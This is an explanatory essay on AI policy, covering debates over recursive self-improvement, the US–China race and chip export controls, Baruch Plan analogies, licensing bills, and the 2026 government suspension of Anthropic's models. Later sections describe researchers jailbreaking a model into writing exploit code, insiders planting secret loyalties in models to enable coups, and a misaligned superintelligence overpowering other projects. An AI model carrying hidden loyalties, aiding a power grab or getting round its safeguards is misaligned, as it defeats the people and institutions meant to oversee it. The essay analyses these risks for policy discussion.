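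The effect on progress depends on how quickly returns diminish. Suppose output grows as the input raised to some power. If the power is 0.5, doubling the output takes four times the input. At 0.2 it takes 32 times, and at 0.1 it takes 1,024 times. Logarithmic returns diminish even faster, because each tenfold increase in input adds the same amount to output.

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam applies this to the vast AI workforce that many explosion arguments rely on. He accepts that more agents can finish many separate jobs sooner. But he finds that on a single hard problem, each extra agent adds less than the last, with gains that are logarithmic at best in the clearest experiments with larger teams. Chan and colleagues instead assume that doubling the research workforce makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. Extrapolating both relationships to a billion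 agents gives results that differ by orders of magnitude.

The comparison isn't quite fair. A research programme contains many separate problems, and Naam himself says that agents can divide up independent jobs with little loss. There have also been few experiments, and the technique is changing. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* reports that OpenAI has begun to train some models alongside other agents, with tools for messaging each other. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics, in 88 hours. Naam answers that the number of agents doesn't show how much the additional ones contributed. Repeating the attempt with a hundred agents would help measure their contribution.

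Smith summarises a bolder reply from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who thinks AI research is much like mathematics, where models went from poor to superhuman within a few years because they could check their answers and practise thousands of times. Once AI matches the best human researchers, Patel expects each copy to do about fifty times as much work in a week as a person. However, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that although AI progress has accelerated, each further unit of progress takes more resources, and they conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

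Naam's argument rules out an explosion only while his numbers remain correct. He expects a self-sustaining loop to need conceptual breakthroughs, and he doubts that running more copies of today's models will produce them. If a new generation of models could produce them, his own reasoning would instead support the case for an explosion.

### What is the "self" that improves?

Another difficulty with counting agents is that copies of one model tend to think alike. Salvaggio compares a closed self-improvement loop to a microphone placed so near its own loudspeaker that the sound feeds back and becomes a howl. To keep improving, the loop needs fresh variety and a way to tell good ideas from bad, and people currently provide much of both. Salvaggio therefore asks what the "self" in self-improvement refers to. The loop isn't closed if "self" means the model, because the people are outside it.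 If it means the whole company, the company is improving itself with better tools.

Salvaggio's main evidence is a 2026 experiment in which Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from unpublished papers and had the papers' authors judge the results. The agents could build the software they needed, but they made poor use of feedback and persisted with approaches that had plainly failed. The experiment covered only two cases. Salvaggio anticipates the reply that nobody claimed these particular models could improve themselves, and he calls it tempting for people who want to believe that self-improvement is near. The reply is still fair, because later models might learn to choose a research direction.

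*Lossy self-improvement* argues that models will become central to building their successors, but still expects friction to keep progress gradual. As a company adds agents and computing power, the agents increasingly duplicate each other's work and more effort is lost. The essay borrows the "complexity brake" of Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, who argued that progress in understanding intelligence makes further progress harder.

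Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but writes for himself, drew a simpler distinction between weak and strong recursion in November 2026. In weak recursion, a technology helps people make a better version of it, as railways carried the materials for more railways. In strong recursion, which is close to Anthropic's strict sense of RSI, a technology plans and carries out the development of its successor by itself. Ball was responding to METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks. He suspects that people wrote most of the specifications, which would make this weak recursion on a large and fast-growing scale.

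Chollet had made a similar argument nine years earlier, pointing out that self-improving systems are everywhere. Yudkowsky replied that a nuclear weapon is also just a feedback loop, and that what matters is how fast the loop runs. Ball would largely agree. He thinks weak recursion could bring faster gains over the next year or so than any yet seen, along with greater risks from cyberattacks and biology. His distinction allows for a sharp acceleration, but it counts against the claim that AI has begun to direct its own development, and against policies that would ban using AI to improve AI.

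According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR found that human researchers were still in control at Anthropic but also saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

### How the sceptics' predictions have fared

Naam was arguing against an imminent singularity years before the current debate. According to the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, Naam began that earlier case with the computational complexity of problems such as protein folding. The AI program AlphaFold 2 later learned to predict the shapes of a great many proteins accurately without solving every possible case, which suggests that a problem's theoretical difficulty is a poor guide to how far AI can get with it.

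Although Chollet could fairly say in 2017 that existing AI systems were specialised in extremely narrow tasks, a single model can now write software, prove theorems and summarise legal documents. But today's models first learned from an enormous amount of human writing, which fits his view that much of human intelligence resides in civilisation better than it fits Yudkowsky's suggestion that AI might learn to reason from scratch, as AlphaGo Zero learned Go. Chollet's central claim, that no AI will build a better one by itself, remains untested.

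In September Naam saw no signs that AI progress was accelerating. In November METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks. Naam could hardly have known this, because the acceleration is clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The estimate relies on Anthropic's own measure and covers only that company, but Naam's claim now looks wrong for at least one leading developer. His larger claim, that the loop can't yet sustain itself, could still be right, since progress might double in speed and then settle at the new rate.

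The sceptics have done better on cost, as Garicano and Imas's figures show. They have also been right so far that people choose the direction of the research. Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast covers decades and is less than two years old, so there has been little time to test it. They tried to make predictions that could show whether AI is behaving like a normal technology, and a transformed economy by 2030 would show that it isn't.

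## The case for reaching advanced AI first

Many people who want to win the AI race agree that it is dangerous. They argue that somebody will build advanced AI anyway, so it had better be the United States and its allies. Those who make this strategic argument expect an intelligence explosion and want democracies to be ahead when it comes. Others want America to lead in AI for much the same reasons they would want it to lead in aircraft or oil, which are markets, technical standards and military strength. This commercial argument would still apply if progress stayed gradual. Politicians and executives often use the same slogans for both arguments, although the two can lead to opposite advice on whether to sell chips to China.

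### Aschenbrenner's strategic argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the best-known strategic argument in June 2024 in a series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argues roughly as follows:

1. Superintelligence will give whoever has it a decisive military advantage.
2. China will not stay out of the race, and it has a way to catch up.
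3. A dictatorship with superintelligence could make its rule permanent.
4. Democracies can afford to slow down for safety only if they are well ahead.
5. Therefore the United States and its allies must get there first, with as long a lead as possible.

Aschenbrenner illustrates the military advantage with the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, but an American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000. Aschenbrenner expects billions of automated scientists and engineers to fit a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the coalition's. In a very fast intelligence explosion, he thinks a few months might be enough. He also expects the leader to be able to destroy a rival's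 nuclear weapons before the rival could use them, for example by finding its submarines with better sensors.

Military technology would have to be designed and built ten to fifteen times as fast as usual for a two-year lead to open a gap of 20 to 30 years. Aschenbrenner thinks robots would speed up the factories, and hacking might cripple an enemy's forces before anyone had built new weapons. His argument still depends heavily on a fast intelligence explosion, because a country that was a year behind in AI could recover if progress stayed gradual.

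In 2024 he thought China could catch up by building more than the United States and stealing the algorithms. Chinese factories could already make chips with the 7-nanometre technology used in Nvidia's A100, which he considered good enough. He expected electric power to limit the largest data centres more than chips, and China had added about as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. American laboratories had better algorithms, but their security was so poor that he expected China to steal the important ones.

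Dictators have always depended on soldiers and police who might refuse an order, and Aschenbrenner fears that obedient robots would remove this limit. He favours democracy because he doesn't know what the right values are and thinks open societies are better at correcting their mistakes. That is also a reason to fear concentrated power in America, and he admits that anyone with superintelligence would be strongly tempted to abuse it. He hopes the American constitutional tradition would prevent this, even though he wants the government to run AI development as a single national project.

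### Amodei's entente

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, instead proposed an "entente" of democracies in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). The democracies would secure their supply of chips, scale up AI quickly and deny their rivals the same resources. They would use AI to gain military superiority and share its benefits with countries that supported them. As more countries joined, the remaining rivals would eventually do better to accept the same bargain than to compete. Aschenbrenner also wants to offer China a deal, but only once it is clear that America will win.

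Current Affairs, a left-wing magazine, called Amodei's picture of good democracies against bad autocracies "shockingly simplistic". Amodei had also set a limit on the democracies in his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, he wants them to use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries. It is unclear who would enforce that limit on a coalition once it was stronger than everyone else.

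Amodei has since changed his mind about how fast AI should advance, but not about authoritarian states. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, he said that companies couldn't slow down because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Challenges Jensen Huang's Vision of Global A.I. Integration* (2026). By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he was calling for slower progress because AI had begun to accelerate its own development and because of the attack on Hugging Face. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first.

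In May his company, Anthropic, set out its own version in *2028* (2026), which estimates that tighter controls on chips and copying could give America a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic is wary of the word "race" because it suggests a finishing line after which one side has won for good. But it also expects an advantage in chips to compound, leading to better algorithms and then to a durable lead. If leads do compound like this, a country that fell behind could struggle to catch up even without a finishing line.

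### The commercial argument

The Trump administration called its AI Action Plan of July 2025 *Winning the Race*. The plan's case for leadership doesn't need an intelligence explosion, and comes down to this:

1. China and other rivals will go on building AI whatever the United States does.
2. The country with the largest AI industry will set the world's technical standards and gain most of the economic and military benefits.
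3. A country that leads is free to act, while one that follows has to live with other people's technology and rules.
4. Therefore the government should help American AI companies grow and remove whatever slows them down.

The plan proposed lighter regulation, faster permits for data centres, and the export of complete American AI systems, from chips to applications, to friendly countries. A country whose hospitals and ministries rely on American AI would find it expensive to switch to a Chinese system. Anthropic also supports these exports. It fears that China could win customers with models that are slightly worse but much cheaper, and so gain influence over the countries that depend on them.

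Trump's executive orders pursue the same aim. His December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), links AI leadership to "dominance across many domains". *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which he signed on 2 June 2026 as Executive Order 14409, attributes America's lead partly to its refusal to burden the industry with regulation. Under this order, the National Security Agency decides which models have cyber capabilities advanced enough to make them "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. The order states that none of this authorises compulsory licensing.

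The day after Amodei called for slower progress in September, Trump told reporters that "whoever wins AI wins". *President Trump Isn't Buying the AI Doomsday Talk* (2026), published by the conservative website Townhall, expanded on this with a commercial case, arguing that the leading country would become the world's centre for medical research, trade and investment as well as its strongest military power. Trump also suggested that winning would help to deal with the risks, according to *While Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue* (2026). The American government broadcaster VOA reported that, at a summit in Shenzhen in November, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence but added that "we have to watch it".

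Taken literally, Trump's slogan belongs to the strategic argument, because it implies that the race has a finishing line. The commercial argument is a good reason to build power stations and court foreign customers, but a much weaker reason to risk catastrophe, since a country can recover from losing market share. Supporters can answer that there is no such risk, and Trump said that critics were bringing up "things that won't happen". But then they can't also justify urgency by citing people who expect and fear an intelligence explosion.

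### Spending a lead on caution

Aschenbrenner thinks developers may have to pause for about six months during an intelligence explosion to make sure their systems are safe. A country with a two-year lead would still be eighteen months ahead after such a pause, but one with a two-month lead would be four months behind. He therefore wants America to have a large enough lead to use part of it for safety. He doubts that a treaty could replace this lead, because a side that secretly broke the treaty might win everything. Anthropic adds that in a close race, companies may skip safety measures to release sooner, and governments may be reluctant to regulate them.

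America's actual lead over China is much shorter than two years. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei wrote in November that American laboratories were rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models and rarely more than a few months ahead of each other. A six-month pause could therefore use up the whole lead over China. A company that paused alone would have even less time, because an American competitor would overtake it long before a Chinese one did.

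This helps to explain why Amodei wants a law that would prevent every American developer from using a new frontier model to help train later ones for 60 to 90 days, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). He accepts that the size of the lead limits how far democracies can slow down, as Kumari notes in *AI slow down* (2026). If each wait delayed progress by a full 90 days and Chinese laboratories didn't wait, two generations of models would use up six months of the lead. He proposes combining the waiting periods with stricter export controls, which he expects to preserve the lead and so give companies room to be careful, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

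Critics reply that leaders have seldom slowed down when they were ahead. The scientists of the Manhattan Project set out to build an atomic bomb because they feared a German one. By the end of 1944 it was becoming clear that Germany had no bomb, but only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left the project for reasons of conscience. After the war the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, but it kept making bombs during the talks, which failed. The comparison is imperfect, since America was still at war with Japan in 1944, but it does show how easily a project can continue after the original reason for it is gone.

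Trump's statements support the critics. He says America is leading "by a lot" and warns people not to "kill the Golden Goose", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump claims 'sick conspiracy' on AI benefits China, touts US regulatory power*. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve that lead. A government that thinks this way will not use its lead to be more cautious, however large the lead becomes.

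Anthropic offers a small example on the other side. It has postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment, and Amodei says no incident forced the delay. He also says the company has often given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission. But this is his own account, and he concedes that a company at the front also speeds up everyone else. Six weeks is also much shorter than six months, and no company has yet had to make the choice during an intelligence explosion, when it would give up far more with each week of delay.

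### Export controls on chips

Export controls are the main tool for lengthening the lead. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them. Chips suit export controls because they are physical goods that few companies can make, while algorithms can be emailed abroad. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called chips and chipmaking tools the most significant factor in China's progress that the United States can control.

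The restrictions on equipment are meant to stop China from making the chips it can't buy. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light to print very fine circuits, and China has no access to them. It also struggles to mass-produce high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data to an AI chip fast enough to keep it busy.

The rules for finished chips have changed repeatedly. In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring a licence for sales to China of Nvidia's H20, which Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier limits. By July the administration had promised to grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of the revenue. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much more powerful H200 in return for a 25 per cent share. In January 2026 a Commerce Department rule replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case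 review. Washington still allowed some H200 sales under licence in November, according to VOA.

The commercial and strategic arguments about these sales conflict. Supporters see the sales as a way to build American technology into the rest of the world's systems. Amodei asked whether America would also sell nuclear weapons to North Korea because it made a profit for Boeing. He argued in January that China was several years behind in making frontier chips in quantity and that the critical period for AI would probably fall within those years (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In November he urged Congress to pass three bills that would tighten the controls. Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* counts the looser rules among the ways events have departed from Aschenbrenner's expectations.

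The controls have probably reduced China's supply of computing power a great deal. Anthropic cites an analysis which found that Huawei, a leading Chinese maker of AI chips, would produce only 4 per cent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027. Executives at Chinese AI companies also complain of a shortage. So far, Aschenbrenner seems to have overestimated China's chip factories.

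The controls' effect on Chinese models, which are only months behind, is harder to judge. Anthropic blames loopholes for the small gap. Smugglers bring banned chips into China, and American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers there. Chinese companies also use American chips in South-East Asian data centres, because the controls cover chip sales but not remote access. Chinese laboratories also rely on distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. Amodei acknowledged in a July 2026 letter that distillation lets China partly get round the chip controls, according to *Anthropic propõe restrição à venda de chips à China* (2026).

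Another possibility is that a laboratory needs fewer chips to stay close behind than Anthropic supposes. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek came near the performance of American models at lower cost, and some observers concluded that the export controls had failed. Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the controls had become even more important. He told ChinaTalk that DeepSeek's ability to keep up would depend on how many chips it could get. Well over a year later, Chinese laboratories are still close behind, either because loopholes still let them get chips or because chips matter less than he thought. The best test would be to close the loopholes and see whether the gap grows. Anthropic competes with these laboratories, so it has a commercial interest in closing the loopholes whatever the result.

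### Whether racing provokes the race it fears

Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, argues in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the entente would damage American security, whatever one's ethics or politics. His main worry is that nobody knows how to control AI far more capable than people, so the winner of the race would lose control of what it had built. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that America can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react if the United States came close to the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. Aschenbrenner himself expects "tremendous" incentives to strike first, before the leader has pulled away for good.

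Defenders of the race reply that China decided to compete long ago. Anthropic points out that Beijing launched its main programmes to support the chip industry years before the export controls. This shows that China wanted its own chips, but not that it was trying to build superintelligence, and how far it is doing so now is disputed. The defenders also argue that a large lead is safer than a small one, because a rival that can't win has good reason to negotiate. Aschenbrenner would then have America promise not to interfere in China's affairs. But China would have to trust a promise that America could by then break without penalty. And before the lead became that large, there would be a dangerous period in which China could still hope to stop America by force.

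### Whether theft would end the lead

A spy who copies a model's weights, the numbers set by training, can erase an advantage that took the leader years to build. Aschenbrenner thought China would be able to do this unless laboratories became much more secure, and that it might then go through its own intelligence explosion with less caution. He also thought someone could explain the essential algorithms in a one-hour call. If China obtained these secrets, America would have taken the risks of racing and its rival would share the results.

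His remedy is to lock down the laboratories, and chip controls provide a second defence. A thief who stole a model's weights would still need chips to run it, and with a tenth of the leader's chips could run only about a tenth as many AI researchers. Anthropic cites an estimate that with tighter controls, America would have about eleven times as much computing power as China's AI sector. After a theft, the leader would probably stay ahead, but it would feel much less able to pause for six months, which was the purpose of having a lead. Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, is also hard to prevent because it requires only accounts with an AI company and enough chips for the training.

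Aschenbrenner draws hope from the history of nuclear weapons, in which he says America took the lead and then used its power to limit their spread. But the Soviet Union, helped by stolen designs, tested its own bomb in 1949, four years after the first American test. By the time countries signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, five had the bomb. A developer that takes this history seriously may have to slow down to guard against theft before it can race. Anthropic's six-week delay was partly to protect its next model from theft.

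## Whether a few actors or many should control advanced AI

The history of nuclear weapons also matters to the dispute over how many people should control advanced AI. In 1946, before any other country had a bomb, the United States offered to put atomic energy under an international authority. People who want to restrict AI often cite that offer, the Baruch Plan, as a precedent. They fear that if everyone can use very capable AI, somebody will use it to kill a great many people. Their opponents fear that restricting access would let one of the few who still have it seize power.

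### The Baruch Plan

The plan began as a report that a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal gave the State Department in March 1946. The committee concluded that inspections alone couldn't stop countries from building bombs, because much of the work of producing nuclear fuel is also needed to produce a weapon. It therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and thorium from the mine onwards and run the dangerous plants itself. Any country caught refining its own uranium would be breaking the rules, so inspectors would no longer have to guess at its intentions. Once the controls were in place, the United States would give up its bombs.

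President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch told the delegates that they were choosing "between the quick and the dead", as the Carnegie Endowment's *The Quick and the Dead* (2005) recounts. He had added punishments for violators and a rule that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape them.

The Soviet Union replied that countries should first ban atomic bombs and destroy the existing ones, then work out inspections. The American plan would have opened Soviet territory to inspectors while America still had its bombs, whereas the Soviet plan would have required America to give up its advantage before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building. Soviet leaders also expected America's allies to outvote them in the proposed authority, and they already had their own bomb programme. At the end of 1946 the UN's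 atomic commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could go no further without Soviet consent.

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) found that radical schemes like the Baruch Plan can win broad support when a technology threatens human existence, but that the support can be "tenuous and cynical". The campaign group ControlAI is more hopeful, and its *Cold War to Code War* presents the plan as the alternative to decades of narrow escapes from nuclear war. This is true only if the Soviet Union would have complied, and its secret programme gives little reason to think it would have. Los Alamos National Laboratory does credit the plan with influencing later nuclear safeguards.

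AI would be harder to control than uranium because a trained model is a file that anyone can copy, while uranium is heavy, radioactive and found in certain places. The nearest equivalent to uranium is the advanced chip, and most proposals for restricting AI depend on controlling chips in some way. According to CIRSD, a think tank in Belgrade, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and the AI critic Gary Marcus have supported something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for AI, but several nuclear policy experts have advised against copying nuclear governance closely.

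### A national project

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as people at every kind of thinking. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reported that this was the commission's top recommendation. According to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*, the government would give leading AI companies long-term contracts and funding. Control would therefore be shared between the government and the few companies building AGI for it.

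Secrecy and export controls would keep others out. The plan assumes that America can stay ahead and that its government will not abuse the power it gains. Its main advantage is that a merged project could pause for safety without an American competitor overtaking it. But in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought pointed out that a single government-backed project might alarm China and intensify the race between the two countries, in which case the merged project would be no freer to pause than the companies are now.

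### One laboratory for the world

Other proposals are modeled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory that a group of countries fund together. Many would give researchers a public laboratory with enough chips to do serious work, without restricting anyone else. CERN itself has never had a monopoly on particle physics.

In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which would be the only institution in the world permitted to develop advanced AI. Its members would be states that forbid everyone else to train a model with more than a set amount of computation, and the consortium would share the benefits of its work among the member states.

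MAGIC assumes that every country with many advanced chips will join, that members can detect large training runs in each other's territory, and that nobody can build a dangerous model below the computing limit. The last assumption gets weaker with time. If algorithms become twice as efficient every year, a model that takes 1,000 units of computation to train today will take about 31 in five years. The limit would have to keep falling and would eventually restrict ordinary research.

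The consortium would also face the problem that defeated the Baruch Plan. America would have to hand over its lead before it knew whether China would comply, and China would have to trust an institution that America might dominate. Supporters can answer that the most advanced chips are easier to count than uranium was in 1946, because only a few factories make them. This would make an agreement easier to verify, but the countries would still have to be willing to sign it.

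### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) argued against a Manhattan Project for AI. They think a rival would attack such a project rather than wait for it to succeed. They want to use this threat to keep the peace, since a great power has little reason to try to dominate the world through AI if it knows the others will sabotage the attempt. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

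*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that a state begin by spying on its rival's laboratories. If it found a project that threatened to give the rival control over everyone else, it could secretly corrupt the training run, then launch cyberattacks on the power supply or chips, and as a last resort bomb the data centre. The paper suggests that states explain these steps to each other in advance and build data centres far from cities, so that an attack is less likely to kill people or start a war. The great powers would also keep dangerous AI from terrorists by tracking chips, guarding model weights and building safeguards into their models. A few states would share control, and they could still compete in less dangerous AI.

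For this kind of deterrence to work, a state has to notice a rival's project in time and be able to stop it without provoking something worse. Nuclear deterrence is simpler because a country retaliates only after an attack that nobody could miss. With AI, a country would have to attack first, based on what its spies believed a rival's computers were doing. An intelligence explosion driven by software alone would be especially hard to spot, since the rival might not need new buildings or more chips.

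Sabotage also tends to delay a project rather than end it. The computer worm Stuxnet wrecked perhaps a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, and Iran later installed many more. A delay could still be enough if the two sides used it to negotiate. Even an uncertain threat of sabotage can make a bid for dominance look unwise. But a government that expected sabotage might hide or disperse its AI work, which would make everyone else more suspicious.

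### Licences

A licensing system would leave AI in private hands but let the government decide who could build or release the most capable models. Many countries regulate banks and new drugs this way. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills before the American Congress in December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and allow the government to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes furthest towards licensing, because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The Sanders–Casar bill to ban superintelligence would also require government authorisation for some less capable models, according to *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (Tom's Guide, 2026).

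Requiring a licence to release a model may come too late if the danger is self-improvement, because a company can use a new model for AI research for months without releasing it. The SAFE AI Act, another of the three bills, would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before they are used internally.

Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed a stricter system, modelled on the oversight of national banks. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that AI companies worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, and smaller ones would need one from a new federal authority. Each charter would last ten years. Companies could own AI systems or the infrastructure that runs them, but not both, and their boards would have to include a union representative and a public-interest advocate. The proposal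 is only a framework so far and doesn't define "AI company", but it shows that licensing can limit the power of large companies as well as keep newcomers out.

Licensing works only if officials can recognise a dangerous model and the companies don't end up controlling the regulator. A national system also has no authority over foreign laboratories. People in the licensing country can still download and run the open-weight models those laboratories release.

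### Restriction as companies and governments practised it in 2026

Companies began restricting their own models, and choosing whom to trust with them, before any of these designs became law. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. The company gave access only to a group of partners, so that they could repair important programs before attackers had anything similar. OpenAI did much the same in September with GPT-6 Astra. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI said only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities.

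The American government took over that choice in June. Anthropic had just released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to partners in its cybersecurity programme, Project Glasswing. On 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government ordered it to cut off both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed the order came in a letter from the Commerce Department. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everybody.

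The government could apply the order to foreigners inside the United States because American law treats giving them controlled technology as a "deemed export". Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a note by lawyers, describes the order as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model*, reports that officials had earlier discussed barring foreign nationals from working on such models, but never included the idea in a draft of the June executive order.

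A report by Amazon researchers prompted the order. They had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this gave attackers nothing new. In the company's tests, less capable models could find the same flaws, and every model it tried, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic wanted its product back, but if its tests are right, the order withheld a capability that was already available elsewhere. Officials may also have had another reason for the order. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* mentions an unconfirmed claim that they feared a group with links to China would use the flaw to reach Mythos.

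The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic it no longer needed a licence. In return, The Next Web reports, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and help develop standards for future models. It also trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

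Four days earlier, OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 to only a few partners because the government asked it to, and it waited for official approval before a wider launch in July. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, regards these events as the start of a licensing system that Congress never voted for. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate but objects that the rules are secret. It warns that under such rules a president could give one political party early access to a new model before an election, or approve a model from a company his family had invested in while holding back a competitor's. Nobody has shown that either has happened. Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process that Congress has set out in law.

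The order showed that a government can take a closed model away from hundreds of millions of people within hours. Supporters of restriction need governments to have this power, which their opponents fear.

### How a few controllers could seize power

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how a small group could use AI to take over a country, even one with a long democratic tradition. Like Aschenbrenner, they worry that if AI could fight and govern, a coup would no longer need soldiers and officials, who might refuse to take part.

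They describe several ways this could happen. A president might replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey him personally. The head of an AI company, or someone else with access to its training process, might give its models a secret loyalty. That loyalty could pass to later models, including those that armed forces and ministries buy. A small group might keep the most capable model to itself and use it to plan strategy, persuade people and break into computers, while everyone else had much weaker models. An intelligence explosion would make all this easier by widening the leader's advantage.

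No one has carried out such a coup, and today's models and robots couldn't replace an army. But people who want to restrict AI because they expect it to be extremely powerful soon can't easily dismiss the scenario. An AI that can help a terrorist kill millions can presumably also help a president or an executive overthrow a government.

Davidson and his colleagues want developers to train models to refuse to help with coups, and outside experts to check the models for secret loyalties. They also want several institutions to have access to the most capable systems, so that each can resist the others. Legislatures, courts and rival companies might all have their own AI, while the general public would still not have the most dangerous capabilities. None of these remedies requires anyone to publish a model's weights.

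Altman has argued for distributing control of AI more widely. In August 2026 he said he feared that a handful of companies or people would control AI and leave everyone else without a say, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026). OpenAI maintains that the future will be safer if power is broadly distributed, because more people can help build defences. But the company still withholds the weights of its most capable models and decides who gets Astra's cyber functions, so its practice is closer to the position of Davidson and his colleagues than its statements suggest.

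### One project or several

A single project's staff might also overlook a serious fault in their model, or a spy might steal the weights, and no other project at the same level could notice the problem or contain it. Hadshar and Davidson were unsure whether a single project would be more secure, because a government could protect one project better than many, but that project would also be a more attractive target. They tentatively concluded that merging the Western projects would be a mistake, mainly because it would concentrate so much power.

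Having more projects doesn't always reduce the risk of an accident. Suppose each project has a 10 per cent chance of producing a dangerously misaligned model. With three independent projects, the chance that at least one fails is about 27 per cent, but the chance that all of them fail is only 0.1 per cent. Several projects are therefore much safer than one if the safe projects can contain the one that went wrong, but more dangerous if a single misaligned superintelligence can defeat everybody. Real projects are less independent than this, because they use similar methods and hire each other's staff.

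### Established companies and open models

Restriction tends to help the companies that are already ahead. If meeting the conditions of a licence costs $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue can easily afford it, but the expense might stop a new competitor from starting. The largest companies are also likely to influence the rules. After the June suspension, Anthropic began writing a common standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners for judging the severity of jailbreaks (tricks that get round a model's safeguards). Anthropic has invited others to join and wants the eventual rules to apply to every frontier developer. But companies that easily meet a standard have no reason to notice if it is too hard for smaller ones.

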